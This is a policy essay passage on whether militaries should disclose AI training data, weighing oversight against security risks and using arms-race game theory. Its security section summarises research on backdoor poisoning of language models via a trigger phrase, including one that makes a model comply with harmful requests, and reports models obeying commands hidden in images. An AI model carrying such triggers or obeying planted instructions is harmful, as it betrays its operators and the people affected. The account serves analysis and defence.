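Where the argument does apply, secret oversight can meet only part of it. A regulator with access to the records could order an army to delete unlawful ones, which would protect people who never learned of the problem, but those people still could not contest the use of their own data. An army that bought records in bulk cannot notify people one by one, and some of them may be people it is trying to find. A general public notice is the only practical way to reach them. The army could state, for example, that it trains targeting software on phone-location records bought from commercial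 brokers, and name the countries and years they cover. This is the case that most needs a public statement, but there is also a strong reason not to release the records themselves, because publishing them would expose the people the argument is meant to protect.

### Confidence between states

The last argument follows from Marijan's point that secrecy breeds suspicion. A state that wants to reassure a suspicious rival has to disclose something to that rival, and review by cleared auditors at home is no substitute.

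Marijan proposes a binding treaty that would set clear limits and require human control over decisions to use force, supplemented by voluntary measures and exchanges of information. These exchanges could take place at existing meetings, including the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which have drawn China as well as Western states. Canada and Portugal lead a group under the US-led Political Declaration that is meant to work out good practice on accountability and transparency. Marijan does not expect outside bodies to evaluate or certify military AI in the near term, so her plan relies on what states agree to tell each other. As a precedent she mentions nuclear weapons, where some states have disclosed how many delivery systems and roughly how many warheads they have, though these counts do not show a rival how to defeat a missile.

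Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that a voluntary consortium of states set shared testing standards and revise them as the technology changes. The standards would cover benchmarks, how well a system must perform when conditions change, and how to document failures that appear after deployment. Each government would test its own systems with its own staff, and states could set the standards without disclosing sensitive details. The proposal does not require disclosure of training data. Its weakness is that a rival would have only the government's word that a system passed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that the consortium could also coordinate audits and verify compliance, but that would be hard if no outsider could see the tests.

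Marijan also cites the political scientist James Marquardt, who found that powerful countries such as the United States promote transparency for their own strategic purposes. China could therefore read an American request for openness as an attempt to gain an advantage. Of the five arguments, this one gives the least support to disclosing training data. A neighbour worried about the air force's recogniser wants to know whether the drones will cross the border and whether a person will approve each attack. It would learn neither from the line about snow, which would help it hide its tanks.

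### When the military does not have the data

All five arguments assume that the armed forces hold the data and could show it to someone, which may be false when they build on a commercial foundation model. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that nobody can properly trace the data in such models, or the people who labelled it and rated the model's answers during training. Traceability, meaning a record of every component through development and manufacture, is normally a core requirement for military equipment.

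A military that has no record of a model's training data has a security problem. Someone could plant harmful examples on web pages that a company later collects for training, or a worker paid to rate answers could deliberately reward bad ones. The military has little chance of ruling this out if it does not know where the data came from or who handled it. Secrecy about training data usually protects an armed force from its enemies, but when the company also withholds the data from the military, the military cannot check its own tools.

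A security clearance does not guarantee access to the data, because the barrier is commercial. Toh and Ayoub report that companies selling to police and intelligence agencies have used intellectual property law and confidentiality agreements to make the agencies withhold information. In 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, asked suppliers to fill in worksheets on how they met the Pentagon's AI principles. A review the next year found that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information, and even basic details about how their algorithms worked. The Pentagon also lacked suitable staff and tools to check the answers. The unit took the guidelines off its website in 2025.

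Contracts are the most direct remedy. Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to negotiate rights to data that would let it audit commercial systems and monitor their risks. Marijan wants suppliers to document how they developed and tested a system and any limitations or biases they know of. She warns that suppliers can game their own certificates, so somebody has to check them. The trend in purchasing makes both proposals harder to carry out, because the Pentagon increasingly buys through flexible agreements that give contractors more room to keep their intellectual property. Spending on these agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. A contract also cannot produce records that the maker never kept, and a company that collected billions of web pages may be unable to say who wrote many of them.

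*Mind the Gap* raises the option of building models only for the military, from sources it can trace, so that a lawyer or auditor would have something to inspect. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker acknowledge that such models would still make mistakes, and that an adversary who could see their outputs might still extract some of the training data. In the meantime they want military systems kept separate from commercial models, and they cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use. By March 2026, however, the Pentagon had certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for its classified systems, according to Toh and Ayoub.

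### What the data would explain, and who would act on it

A sceptic can accept all five arguments and still doubt that the data would help anyone. Nobody can predict what a neural network will do by looking through 100,000 images, because its behaviour also depends on its design and on how engineers trained it. Research on explaining such networks is limited too. In one common method, researchers train a simpler model to approximate the network and then explain the simpler model. Marijan cites critics who call the result "ersatz understanding".

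Training data can even give people false reassurance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon trained on data from many climates but tested only in temperate Europe. Engineers who keep adjusting it to do well in those tests may make it worse in the tropics, even though the training set included tropical images. Someone who read only the datasheet would be reassured by those images. For this reason, Simmons-Edler and colleagues rank performance in realistic conditions above the ability to interpret a model.

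The objection holds against anyone who wants training data instead of tests, but a reviewer needs both. Gaps in the data are more informative than its contents. A datasheet can show that the recogniser had little chance to learn about snow, though not that it learned to identify tanks in the desert correctly. The labelling rule shows what the developers asked the software to find.

Nathan Gabriel Wood, in a 2024 article that Marijan discusses, objects that explanations are more useful to designers and troubleshooters than to soldiers, who need to know "when it will function correctly and when it won't". An explanation may even mislead soldiers by making a system seem more reliable than it is. Marijan replies that investigators still need explanations after the event, and that soldiers should know what a reported accuracy rate is based on. Meeting Wood's own standard also requires data. A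 commander can work from one page that reads "reliable in summer desert, unproven in snow", but whoever writes that page has to know the conditions in which the system was trained and tested. Wood's argument is a good reason not to send datasets to commanders, but it doesn't weaken the case for showing them to reviewers.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford raised a more general problem in a 2018 article that Marijan also draws on. Transparency assumes that somebody will use the information, so they ask whether overseers have "the motivations, skills, and associations" that oversight requires. They would also examine the whole system of people and machines rather than only the software. Examples from military AI support their concerns. The Defense Innovation Unit had the suppliers' worksheets but could not assess them. Government auditors warned about the US target database, but it had not been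 replaced before the strike on Minab.

Their point weakens the case for publishing datasets more than the case for cleared auditors. Few readers of a public dataset could stop a purchase or ground a drone, while an auditor can have the skills, access and legal power to do both. But auditors and testers inside a defence ministry work for the people they check. Hegseth cut both the testing office and the civilian harm teams, and those offices' rights to see data were no help once the staff had gone. A minister can't dismiss the public or a legislature in the same way. So even someone who thinks cleared auditors are the right readers has reason to want a short public summary of each system and an auditor who answers to the legislature.

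## What a rival could do with disclosed training data

Security objections to disclosure concern four dangers. In evasion, a rival alters an object or image so that a trained system misreads it. In data poisoning, a rival plants false or harmful examples in data that the other side will train on. A rival could also use the data to learn about sensors, sources and the places under watch, or train its own system on it. Rivals can do some of this without any disclosure, so the risk from a given disclosure depends on how much it would add.

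### Evasion

A neighbour would need only the line "2% snow", or the datasheet's warning that snow is scarce, to learn how to hide its tanks from the air force's recogniser. It would not need any of the images. Without either clue, it could still find the weakness by noticing which of its columns the drones missed, but it would take longer and lose vehicles in the process. Once the air force had flown through a winter, retrained the recogniser and checked that it worked in snow, it could publish the old figure with little harm.

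A more technical attacker looks for a small change, such as a pattern on a vehicle's roof, that makes the recogniser give the wrong answer while a person still sees a tank. If it has a copy of the recogniser, it can search for such a change directly. If not, it can train a substitute, find a change that fools it and hope that the same change fools the original. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, consider this the most realistic kind of attack, because the attacker does not interact with the original until the attack itself. The attacker does need training data, which they say usually comes from public sources. Military data is often not public, so publishing it could give a rival the data it needs to train a substitute. In C4ISRNET's *Want better AI for the DoD?* (2021), a practitioner also feared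 that an enemy could use leaked training data to reverse-engineer military algorithms.

Experiments disagree about how much the original data helps. *TransferBreaker* (2026) presents a defence for speech-recognition software and tests it against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. An attacker whose substitute had learned from exactly the same recordings as the target could raise the target's word error rate to between 45% and 53%, within 8 to 9 points of what an attacker with the target itself achieved. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), by contrast, found that the choice of data hardly mattered. Attacks on general models that match pictures with text succeeded 69.2% of the time when prepared with one public image collection and 65.4% with another. The choice of substitute model mattered much more. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025), on software that detects break-ins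 to computer networks, reports that attacks carry over less well when the substitute's data differs from the target's.

One explanation is that a general model has learned from so many pictures that an attacker can use almost any collection to imitate it. A narrow model trained on images from one infrared camera depends on the peculiarities of that camera. A rival can photograph its own tanks but cannot easily reproduce those peculiarities. If this explanation is right, the full dataset would help an attacker most against the narrow systems that armed forces build for themselves. However, none of these experiments involved a military recogniser, and the attackers altered digital files, whereas a pattern painted on a tank has to work from many angles and in changing light.

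Fenaux and colleagues also measured what happens when a defender reveals only whether it has hardened its model against such attacks, which is much less than revealing a dataset. They tried nine attacks across 181 image classifiers. The table gives the average share of small photographs from a public collection that the target model misclassified.

| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
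| No attack | 6% | 12% |
| Attack prepared on an ordinary substitute | 77% | 15% |
| Attack prepared on a hardened substitute | 27% | 21% |

An attacker does better if its substitute model matches the target, so it gains from knowing whether the target has been hardened. But when Fenaux and colleagues worked out each side's best strategy, the defender lost only 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points by announcing its choice in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image collection, and nothing in the other seven. The loss was small because hardening is usually the better choice, so an attacker would have assumed it anyway. They still regard the loss as a warning, since the defender had revealed only one fact. The result is some evidence that one-line disclosures about method do little harm, but it can't show how much harm publishing a dataset would do, because the substitutes had broadly the same training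 data as the targets from the start.

Attackers can also target a model without its training data. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, reviewed dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington. One group, which included researchers from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), built a substitute model from the outputs of several other models and then developed attacks against it. Another, at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, hid written commands inside pictures of tanks and warships and reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude obeyed them. These methods work on models whose answers an attacker can see. The public cannot query the software inside a drone, but an enemy that recovered an intact drone might get its image-recognition model, and would then have little use for the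 training images.

### Data poisoning

To poison the air force's training data, the neighbour has to get its own examples into a later version of the collection, since reading the existing images doesn't let it change them. It therefore needs to know where the next images will come from. The provenance section of a datasheet records this, including the contractor's name, the commercial suppliers and any websites. Marijan's warning that openness could show an attacker where to poison a system's data applies more to these entries than to the images. The public summary gives a poisoner almost no help because it identifies the labeller only as "a contractor", and the neighbour would need the name to know whose staff to bribe.

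An attacker may need very few examples to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of four sizes on text containing a small number of poisoned documents. The documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents, but about 250 were enough at every size, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

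If an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the collection, a bigger collection offers more places to hide them. Before this study, researchers had generally assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Secrecy about the rest of the collection gives little protection, because these attackers did not need to know what else was in it. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) makes a similar point about image classifiers. A data supplier usually does not know how the buyer will train on the data, but the attack still worked when the researchers prepared it on a model of a different design from the one attacked.

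Souly and colleagues tested language models with up to 13 billion parameters, and their main attack only made the models produce gibberish. In a smaller experiment, they fine-tuned a trained model on data that included poisoned examples, which made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. Further training on clean data weakened the effect, though not at a predictable rate. The figure of 250 poisoned documents may not hold for a model that recognises tanks. But an army that adapts a commercial language model to summarise intelligence reports is directly exposed to this kind of attack, and ordinary tests can miss it because the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears.

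The clearest case of disclosure helping poisoners concerns lists of web pages. For reasons of cost, privacy and copyright, the makers of many large public datasets publish a list of web addresses instead of the pictures or text, and each user downloads the contents. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that the contents can change between the making of the list and the download, so someone who gains control of a listed page can decide what later users receive. The researchers examined ten popular datasets and found that poisoning them was feasible, although they knew of no real attack. As a fix, they enabled the most widely used download tool to check that each file was still the original. This check requires the dataset's makers to publish a fingerprint of every file, so in this case the remedy was to disclose slightly more.

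An air force that keeps its own fixed copy of the data is safe from this attack until it collects data again. Because it retrains often, a poisoner could use a list of suppliers published in March to target the June version. The air force could avoid most of the danger by naming suppliers only after it stops using them, or by giving the names only to cleared auditors. Disclosure helps a rival much less when a commercial model is trained on the open web, since any rival can guess that the company collected popular websites.

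Keeping training data secret from the force's own staff, however, helps anyone trying to poison it. Random samples are poor at finding a few poisoned documents, as they are at finding rare labelling errors, but an auditor who knows which sources are untrustworthy can throw out everything from them without finding each bad example.

### What the data gives away

An intelligence officer could use the same 100,000 images to study the air force's surveillance. Suppose 3,000 of them show one mountain road on the neighbour's side of the border, on forty different mornings. The neighbour would learn that the air force watches the road, how often and at what hour. It could estimate how well the cameras see from the sharpness of the images, and roughly how high the drones fly from the angle. It might also put its tanks in a valley two kilometres away that never appears in the images.

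Some data is sensitive because of who collected it. If an informant standing beside a road took one of the pictures with a phone, a rival might be able to identify the informant from the camera's position alone. A reviewer who removed names and dates might still miss this.

Other records could show a rival whether its own countermeasures worked. *Ethical, legal, and social challenges of data economy in defence* (Kot, Nebe and Taddeo, 2025) describes companies that record their drones' flights in war zones. The records show when enemy jamming interrupted the link with the operator, which helps the companies build drones that resist jamming, but they would also show the enemy where its jamming succeeded. Brookings' *Why the AI revolution hasn't swept the military* notes that adversaries work to stop the US collecting data on their sensors and equipment. If a force published the radar and radio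 signals its software was trained on, a rival would know which of its signals had been captured and could change them, so the training data would no longer be useful.

A rival can get some of this information without disclosure, by tracking drones on its own radar or buying data that others have carelessly collected. Kot and colleagues cite reports that private companies gathered and sold location data from which foreigners could follow US military and intelligence personnel. The companies sold it for commercial reasons, without any government decision to disclose it. But a rival that sees a drone overhead still doesn't know which pictures the analysts kept or what they could recognise in them. It can learn that only from the collection itself, so inference is the use for which disclosing the actual images helps a rival most.

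Releasing 500 sample images instead of all 100,000 is much safer against an attacker who wants to train a substitute model, but it may not protect against an intelligence officer. Those 500 images may be enough to judge the quality of a camera, and a single image can expose a source. A datasheet that names cameras, dates and places carries a similar risk, but it reveals much less if the air force writes "cold climates, 2023 to 2025" in place of coordinates and flight dates. The neighbour would learn little from the summary in the example, which mentions only the force's own drones and a contractor.

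### Copying

To train its own recogniser on the disclosed data, the neighbour would need all or a large part of the images and labels, as well as engineers and computers to use them. A datasheet might suggest what to collect, but the neighbour could not train a recogniser on it.

How useful a copied dataset would be to a rival depends on how well data collected for one purpose serves another. *Messier than Oil*, a 2020 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, argues that China's enormous stores of data are unlikely to give it a military lead, because military AI needs data from its particular environment, and commercial data and models transfer to it poorly. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the report, gives the example of a self-driving tank crossing ground full of shell holes, for which traffic data from civilian cars would be useless.

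Opponents of secrecy can cite this finding, but it concerns commercial data moving into military use, whereas disclosed military data would already be military. CSET also concluded, in favour of secrecy, that a country gains an advantage in a given application when it is the first to have data that is stored, cleaned, labelled and ready for training. Most data is in a much worse state. *It's Time for the Pentagon to Take Data Principles More Seriously*, in War on the Rocks, reports that Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, made this objection to the slogan that data is the new oil. A force that published its full training set would be giving away data that is ready to use, including labels that are slow and expensive to produce.

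The pictures would also be of limited use to a rival because many of them would show its own vehicles. An American recogniser built for a war with China would need many pictures of Chinese vehicles, but a Chinese one would need pictures of American vehicles. China already has better pictures of its own tanks, though it could reuse the pictures of civilian lorries and terrain, and any pictures of American vehicles that the US had included to avoid hitting its own side. Copying would be more useful between enemies with similar equipment, such as Russia and Ukraine, which both use tanks of Soviet design.

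Copied data also becomes less useful over time. *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs to Be Prepared to Answer*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that systems perform poorly without training data that is updated often and closely resembles the place where they are used. A rival with last year's data would have a good starting point but would still need its own supply of new data.

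Later assessments put a higher value on combat data. In *From Data to Victory*, an article in the US military's Joint Force Quarterly, Grossman and Goldman (2026) call the lack of plentiful, high-quality data a fundamental limitation in specialised fields such as warfare. They argue that a force needs a deep understanding of its data more than it needs the newest model. Kot and colleagues think combat data is especially good for building reliable systems because battle conditions are harsh and varied. Sharing the data doesn't use it up, so they recommend that defence ministries share it within a club of members and exclude everyone else.

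These views are compatible with CSET's. A hundred thousand ordinary pictures of lorries and tanks would save a capable rival some months of work. Records of drones flying under jamming are much harder to replace, and their lessons may apply in other wars. So the case against releasing a full dataset is stronger for rare combat data than for routine aerial photographs, even before considering what the photographs reveal.

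### Copying that no government authorised

Military researchers in China have meanwhile been learning from the outputs of American AI models. In July 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which AsiaOne carried as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The review, which rested partly on Cheung's research, found that researchers linked to the PLA widely used distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Some used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and they did so without the US government or the companies disclosing any training data.

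Researchers from a PLA unit in Beijing wanted help with sensitive military source code but could not trust an outside model with classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. According to Cheung, they reported in a paper that the two models' summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for software that sorts social media posts. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not sell access to Claude in China and that it monitors for violations.

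The review is weaker evidence about weapons. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology distilled an image-processing model to fit on a drone, and others at the Academy of Military Sciences did the same with a target recogniser in simulated operations at sea. Reuters does not say that either group started from an American model. Published research also differs from equipment in service. ETO's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* comes closer to actual use because it examined PLA requests for proposals. It found requests to deploy models from DeepSeek and other Chinese companies, some of which had reportedly learned from American models. Reuters reports that Chinese developers dispute that their progress depends on foreign models, and that the start-up Moonshot denied the Trump administration's allegation that it built its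 Kimi K3 model by distillation.

Distillation also has limits. It transfers selected abilities, and Trevor Koverko, who co-founded an AI data company, told Reuters that the smaller models remain less capable than the ones they learn from. Cheung thinks the published papers understate what China can do, because they usually appear one or two years after the work. MyJoyOnline, which also carried the Reuters review, reports that Chinese military researchers fear their own models could be distilled. In January, researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University described how an outsider might copy a model without access to its data or inner workings, and proposed ways to mask what its answers reveal.

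Secrecy about training data does little to stop copying when the public can use the model. It protects the air force's recogniser much better, since the neighbour never sees that system's answers. The Reuters review therefore does not by itself show that secrecy is pointless for a system with no public outputs. A force that puts its own data into a commercial model has more reason to worry about leaks because, as *Mind the Gap* notes, outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a model's answers alone.

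### Clues that combine, and faults the owner can't see

Considering each channel separately may understate the danger, because a rival could combine the statistics, the datasheet, the budget documents, the wreckage of a drone and whatever its spies had collected. At an Army conference in 2019, John Ferrari of the analytics company QOMPLX compared data to ice, which stays cold longer in bags packed around a keg than as a single cube in a glass. C4ISRNET's *Should the Pentagon extract, aggregate or refine data?* (2019) used his remark to explain that data is worth more in combination, which is equally true for an enemy. An official who approves each release separately could disclose ten facts that are harmless on their own but together show where the drones can't see.

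Software makes it easier to combine disclosed training data with other intelligence. Recorded Future (2025), an American intelligence company, describes a patent application in which a Chinese state-owned defence research institute proposed training a military language model on intelligence from open sources, human agents, intercepted signals, imagery and technical analysis. A published American dataset would add to the open sources available for training such a model.

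Disclosure also can't be undone. A government can stop publishing, but it cannot recall the copies, and it doesn't know what methods of analysis will exist in ten years or what other documents will leak. Retraining can make a warning about a model's performance in snow obsolete, but it can't protect an informant whose position a rival has worked out from a photograph. This is a serious reason to withhold raw images even when nobody can name the harm in advance. It is a much less persuasive reason to withhold a general summary, because the possibility that any fact might someday be combined with another would also be a reason not to publish a defence budget.

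The best reply is that secrecy also hides a system's weaknesses from its owner. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Such failures are hard to detect, so commanders may not find out until they fight there. If the rival has done its own tests in the desert, it may be the only side that knows about the problem.

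Research on public models shows how openness exposes such mistakes. Before the work of Fenaux and colleagues, researchers had usually tested hardened models with attacks prepared on ordinary ones. The best of these attacks raised the share of misread pictures by 4.6 percentage points. When Fenaux's team prepared attacks on a hardened substitute, the best one raised it by 17.2 points. Defenders had been overestimating their protection, and the team found this out because other researchers had published the models. Similarly, the researchers who showed that web datasets could be poisoned were able to write a fix because they could examine the datasets.

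Secrecy inside a government can do similar damage without keeping anything from an enemy. The practitioner writing in C4ISRNET in 2021 described a team that waited months for data from other offices, even when senior leaders had made the requests. Some labelling companies also tried to claim ownership of the data they had labelled for the government.

Outside researchers who find a fault usually publish it, though, so a rival can read about it as easily as the owner. The owner of a web dataset can quickly fix a fault in its download tool with a software update. The air force would need a winter to collect its missing snow images, and its neighbour could move tanks in the meantime. Political scientists have modelled a similar difficulty in arms control, where an inspection that proves compliance can also expose a weakness. When a fault takes months to repair, the force has good reason to let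 cleared testers look for it first, perhaps with methods that show them the data without releasing it. That reason weakens once the fault is fixed, and it never justifies keeping the data from the testers.

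## What models of arms races say about sharing information

Suppose the air force's government and its neighbour must each decide whether to publish the datasheets for their vehicle recognisers. Each would learn from the other's datasheets, and outside experts might find faults in both systems, but publishing would also show the other government where a recogniser is weak. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can represent these trade-offs with a few numbers. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one government in two games. Higher is better, and the neighbour's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

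| Own choice | Neighbour's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose | Disclose | 3 | 4 |
| Disclose | Conceal | 0 | 0 |
| Conceal | Disclose | 4 | 3 |
| Conceal | Conceal | 2 | 2 |

The games differ only in which outcome is best for each government. In the prisoner's dilemma, a government does best by reading the neighbour's datasheet and hiding its own. Concealing is the better choice whatever the neighbour does, so both conceal and get 2, although both would have got 3 by disclosing. In the stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, each government prefers to disclose if the other does. Mutual disclosure and mutual secrecy can both last, because neither side gains by changing alone.

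The two games have different remedies, but in both, officials who say "we cannot go first" are right in one sense. A government that discloses while its neighbour conceals gets 0, and it would have got 2 if both had concealed.

In the stag hunt, the obstacle to disclosure is doubt about whether the neighbour will disclose too. If both governments choose at the same moment, disclosing has the higher expected payoff only when the chance that the neighbour will disclose is above two-thirds. If one government publishes first and the neighbour can see it, the neighbour gets 4 for following and 3 for staying silent, so it follows. Going first therefore solves the problem, provided the neighbour has those preferences. A government unsure of that would still do better on average by going first if it thought the neighbour more likely than not to have them.

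In a prisoner's dilemma played once, if one government published a datasheet on its training data, its neighbour would use the datasheet and publish nothing. Disclosure requires changing the payoffs or repeating the game. In a repeated game, each government could publish one datasheet a year and stop permanently if the other stops. A government that cheats gains 1 point in the year it cheats and loses 1 in every later year, so it keeps publishing if it values each year's payoff at least half as much as the previous year's. A treaty with a large enough penalty for concealment would also work, but someone would have to be able to detect the concealment.

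Real rivals may face a prisoner's dilemma or a game in which holding back is also stable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Under some conditions, endless racing is the only stable outcome. When the danger of outrunning safety research is neither very low nor very high, racing and holding back are both stable. The model is about speed rather than disclosure, but it shows that rivals can race without being in a prisoner's dilemma.

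Some historical evidence supports the worry about going first. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that states kept the laws of war mainly when their enemies did, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". His evidence comes from wartime, when a state that holds back alone is at a serious disadvantage, and it fits both games.

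The payoff of 0 for disclosing alone depends on what a government discloses. It may be about right for a full dataset, but a government loses almost nothing by being the only one to publish a summary that mentions only labelled images from its air force's own drones. The game doesn't apply to a force that shows a datasheet only to its own cleared auditors, unless they leak it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

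The games leave out one danger of races, that competitors may skip precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this danger for teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins.

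The winner's safety level is the probability that its project succeeds, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity if a rival succeeds. At enmity 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at enmity 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the safety levels at which no team could do better by changing its own level while the others kept theirs. They do this for three cases: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's.

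To work through the last condition, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses complete safety, the other team can win by choosing a safety level just under 0.7. Winning gives it a payoff of almost 0.7, whereas letting the leader win gives it only 0.5. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to stay ahead, until it reaches 0.6. At that point the other team would have to go below 0.3 to win, for a payoff of at most 0.3, which is what it gets by letting the leader win (half of 0.6).

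The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 therefore gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70% chance of disaster at enmity 1, but complete safety at enmity 0.3 or below.

The next table uses their formulas for two teams. When the maximum capability is larger, teams tend to differ more in capability, so cutting corners changes the winner less often.

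| Enmity | Maximum capability | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each knows its own | If everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the abstract of their 2013 report, Armstrong and colleagues state that the danger increases as teams know more. They note an exception in their discussion. When enmity is 0.5 and maximum capability is 1, teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

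Learning a rival's capability can make the leading team choose more safety or less. Suppose enmity is 1, the maximum capability is 2, and the two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader assumes it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.9. If it learns that the other team is just behind, it chooses 0.1. But if the capabilities are 1.0 and 0.2, the leader chooses 0.5 when it knows only its own capability and 0.8 when it learns how far ahead it is.

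As the range of capabilities grows, it becomes more dangerous for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Teams that know only their own capabilities take large risks only when they are weak, so disaster is likely only if both are weak. When they also know each other's, disaster is likely whenever the two teams are close in capability. If the maximum capability doubles, pairs of weak teams become about a quarter as common, but pairs of close teams only about half as common.

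Teams that know nothing are safest because each has an even chance of winning and can't tell whether it would gain by cutting corners.

### When knowing a rival's strength helps

In that model the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed this assumption. They let luck play a part and measured how much with a number they call decisiveness, or *m*. If two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

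exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

At *m* = 0, each competitor has an equal chance of winning the race. A competitor with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time at *m* = 5 and 99% of the time at *m* = 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

In their model, states that know no capabilities at all are never in more danger than states that know only their own. Whether states are safer knowing each other's capabilities as well depends on how decisive the race is (*m*). In the case they plot, with enmity 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge below about *m* = 6 and more dangerous above it. At *m* = 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. When *m* is close to 0, open and private knowledge are equally safe because cutting corners gains nothing. Even in a completely decisive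 race, open knowledge is more dangerous only if the range of capabilities is wide enough for the level of enmity, as the table above shows.

Close rivals who know they are close cut corners only because a small gain would decide the race. Once luck matters more to the outcome, both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability have less reason to change their behavior, and the weak ones keep taking risks.

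Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical races. In the late 1950s the Soviet leadership exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing how far behind it was. Revealing information can also speed up a race. When the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, showed the United States that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, the US government gave new priority to a delayed satellite project.

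They chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't test it. The missile example is also about how many missiles a country built, whereas the model is about precautions. And Soviet leaders had a good reason not to prove that they had only 4 missiles, since an enemy who knew this might have thought it could destroy them all.

Part of the benefit of open knowledge comes from states competing less when they discover they are far behind, but people don't always respond that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also reacted to their opponent's last move. Players in an experiment aren't governments, but the finding suggests that news of a rival's lead could make a government rush. In a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the rival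 that is behind leaves a risky technology alone until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable.

Vehicle recognisers are probably among the less decisive military technologies. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting in a contest over a new fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because losing is only slightly worse than winning. A recogniser that is two points more accurate than a rival's gives a similarly small advantage. If so, the model supports openness about how well such systems perform. But governments act on how decisive they believe a technology is, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can by itself raise the danger.

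### Openness that catches cheating and openness that exposes a state

A state can tell a rival about its capabilities, but the rival may not believe it. Inspections could settle the doubt, but they have drawbacks. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states seldom agree to limit weapons when an agreement would save both sides money. In their model, one state might arm secretly, and the other watches for signs of it. An agreement lasts only if it meets two conditions.

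The watching state must have a good enough chance of detecting cheating to deter it. Suppose that secret arming costs 1 and has a 20% chance of success in a given year, and that success brings a gain of 40 over having no agreement. The expected gain from cheating is then 8 minus 1, or 7. The agreement is worth 10 to the state that might cheat, and that state loses this value if its new weapon appears or if the other side catches it before then. If the chance of detection is *t*, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8*t*). Ignoring any discount for the future, this loss reaches 7 when *t* is 62.5%. For a weapon with a gain of only 30, a detection chance of 37.5% would be enough.

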